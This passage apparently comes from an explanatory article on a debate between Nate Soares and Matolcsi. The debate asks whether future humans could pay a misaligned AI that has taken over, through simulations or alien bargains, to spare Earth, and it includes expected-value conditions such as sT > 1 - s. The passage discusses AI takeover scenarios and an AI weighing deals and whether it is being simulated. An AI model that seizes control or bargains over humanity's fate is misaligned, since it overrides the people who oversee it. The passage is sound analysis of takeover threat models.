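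Nate Soares, an AI researcher who had earlier argued that humanity shouldn't expect decision theory to save it, replied that the number of simulations does not matter by itself. An AI that cares about the outside world will consider how many resources it gains in total, so the condition is again $NR > V$. Matolcsi agreed that such an AI would see no difference between a million simulations that each give it ten planets and one that gives it ten million. But he added that the first AI to take over might reason less carefully, as many people do, and give more weight to the likelihood that it was in a simulation. Soares thought that a plan that relies on the AI making a particular kind of mistake is no easier to carry out than building an AI that shares human values.

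Soares also doubted that the lucky worlds could afford to pay. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of success because she doesn't know how hard the problem is. If it turns out to be too hard for a civilisation like ours, nearly every version of us fails, not just 80% of them. Let $s$ be the proportion of worlds, by weight, in which humans succeed, and let each of these pay $T$ planets in total. The AI's expected gain exceeds the loss of one planet if

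$$sT > 1 - s$$

If humans succeed in one world in a million, each successful world has to give up about a million planets for each planet saved, which is a tiny share of a universe. But if success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips in a row, $s$ is $2^{-75}$ and each successful world has to give up about $4 \times 10^{22}$ planets for each one saved. Soares estimates that the survivors could then hardly secure a single star for the losers, even by giving up everything they had.

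Matolcsi replied that the worlds that rescue ours could have separated from it before the last minute, as long as they contain civilisations similar enough to ours that somebody there would make the same promise. Soares accepted that fifty years of chance events could easily change the outcome, since different people would have been born. But civilisations that separated from ours so long ago would have many other doomed worlds to rescue, and less reason to care about ours in particular.

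The AI may also get offers from others. An AI in another doomed world might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this one turns its last planet into staples. Soares expects the humans' offer to compete with many such offers, most of which probably don't come from simulators. Matolcsi had considered a related problem, that the AI might have too many different possible simulators to know whom to please, but he thought few of them would be as likely as a successful humanity. Another reader pointed out that the AI could run its own simulations after it won, to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore the humans. The humans could then expect to bargain for a share only about as large as their original chance of winning, however many simulations either side ran. Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to outbid humans willing to give up far more than one planet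 for Earth.

The promise may not be credible. One commenter saw no way for people now to bind their descendants, who will no longer be in danger and may prefer to keep the planets. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a vow if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his wealth.

As the two men began drawing up a bet, Matolcsi changed Soares's mind on part of the argument. Soares had thought the rescuers couldn't work out which AIs really arise and would waste most of their payments on ones that never exist. He now accepted that they could wait until a species in their own region of space was about to build a dangerous AI, and then test that AI. He also conceded that a more than negligible share of aliens might pay because of an implicit agreement to rescue one another.

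But Soares thinks this makes the simulation unnecessary. If aliens would secretly watch an AI and give it two stars for leaving one to its makers, they could instead contact it openly, buy the makers for one star and give the makers the other. He therefore thinks it is clearer to say that the AI might sell copies of us to aliens. Some buyers might treat us kindly, but others would have their own purposes, and he expects the results to be strange more often than pleasant. Matolcsi still wanted humans to run some simulations, so that an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would have to consider that it might be in one.
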